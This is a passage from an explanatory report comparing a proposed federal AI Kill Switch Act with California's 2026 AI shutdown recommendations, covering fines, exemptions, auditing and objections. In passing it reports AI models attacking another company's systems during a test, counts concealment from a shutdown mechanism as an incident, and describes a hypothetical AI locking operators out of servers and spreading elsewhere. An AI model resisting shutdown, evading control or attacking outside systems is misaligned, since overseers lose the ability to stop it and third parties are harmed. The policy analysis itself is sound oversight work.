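5. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days of that request, the request fails.

The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The company has to preserve the weights, so the "kill" in the bill's title is a suspension. Investigators can study the model, and the company can restart it if the order ends.

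The maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order is $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. But a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still gain by staying online. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

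The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. This exception makes sense for a test in a sealed environment, where developers want to see dangerous behavior, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the exception stopped applying when the models reached another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exception still applied. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exception whenever a test affects an outside system.

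Another clause could excuse a broken switch. The bill doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable when a company finds the defect in a drill. But the bill doesn't explicitly require drills, so a company might discover the defect only when it tries to obey an emergency order.

### California's order and recommendations

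In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to build in the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, with an executive order. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, but doesn't require any company to install a switch. According to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the order asked the group to consider a switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organization continually verifying that the switch works.

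Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also proposes that companies develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their own models. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026), the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system.

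Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes how companies would work with cloud providers on ways to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would test these procedures regularly, including whether a model could resist them. According to the California report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and a complete shutdown is a last resort.

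The federal bill and the California proposal differ most in when an official may act. The California details in the table come mainly from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control |
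| Size of the stop | In proportion to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| During a challenge | A request to reconsider doesn't suspend the order | The order applies at once, but a court can suspend it temporarily |
| Afterwards | Inspection and a report to Congress | An end to the order when the danger has passed, then an investigation |
| Companies' deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk |

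California could act before anyone was hurt, but officials would have to rely on a prediction. The federal bill requires an incident to have happened already, so federal officials would usually have firmer evidence, but they may be too late to stop an attack that takes an hour. They could still act before any damage in some cases, because the bill counts concealment from a shutdown mechanism as a covered incident even if it causes no harm.

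Neither proposal was law in late November 2026. On November 26, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before Newsom left office. Lawmakers were due to return on December 7.

### The case for a mandate

Lieu's main argument is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". A company that has agreed in advance on who can order a stop, and has practiced it, will lose less time than one that has to call its lawyers first. He wanted the bill passed in 2026 because closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services, were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A mandate is also most likely to work for closed models, because the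 developer controls the servers or has contracts with the companies that do.

Companies also have a financial reason to delay a shutdown. A provider that stops its model loses revenue at once and may lose customers to a competitor, while much of the harm from continuing falls on other people. A legal duty to stop applies to competitors too, and an official who orders the stop doesn't lose sales.

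Outside auditors could show whether a switch works before anyone needs it, but they may hesitate to fail a client. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The California recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their own.

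### Objections to a mandate

Companies objected to SB 1047 on technical grounds in 2024. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly opposed the bill, and *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports criticism of its "technically infeasible requirements". The objection is strong for published weights, because no developer can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, but weak for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as the June suspension demonstrated. A workable law therefore has to specify which copies a company must be able to stop. The federal bill refers to a company's own technology and directs the Secretary to consider how developers make weights available, but leaves the details to later rules.

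Critics also object that officials would receive a large power with vague limits. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly asks what evidence would set off a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The federal bill partly addresses these concerns with its thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million. Its definition of losing control is much looser and covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which could include ordinary software faults. The requirement of a proportionate response limits the damage from a loose definition, but the same official would decide what is proportionate.

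A shutdown can be dangerous. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, an unannounced stop could delay treatment. The bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. A backup system would reduce that disruption, but it may fail if the hospital has never tried working without the model. The switch would also attract attackers, because anyone who controlled it could shut down thousands of organizations at once. It would therefore need strong protection, but every added check would slow down a legitimate stop.

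The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that has locked its operators out of their own servers while it attacks air traffic control. A kill switch that ran on those servers would be useless, so the operators would need a control on separate equipment, such as a way to cut the servers' power or network connection. That would stop the attack only if it depended on those servers and the system hadn't already started programs elsewhere.

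Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The objection applies more to the federal bill than to the California recommendations, which ask for regular tests and cooperation with cloud providers. The bill would require a rule on shutdown capability within 90 days of becoming law, but would give the government 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies might therefore have to build their switches before the standards are published.
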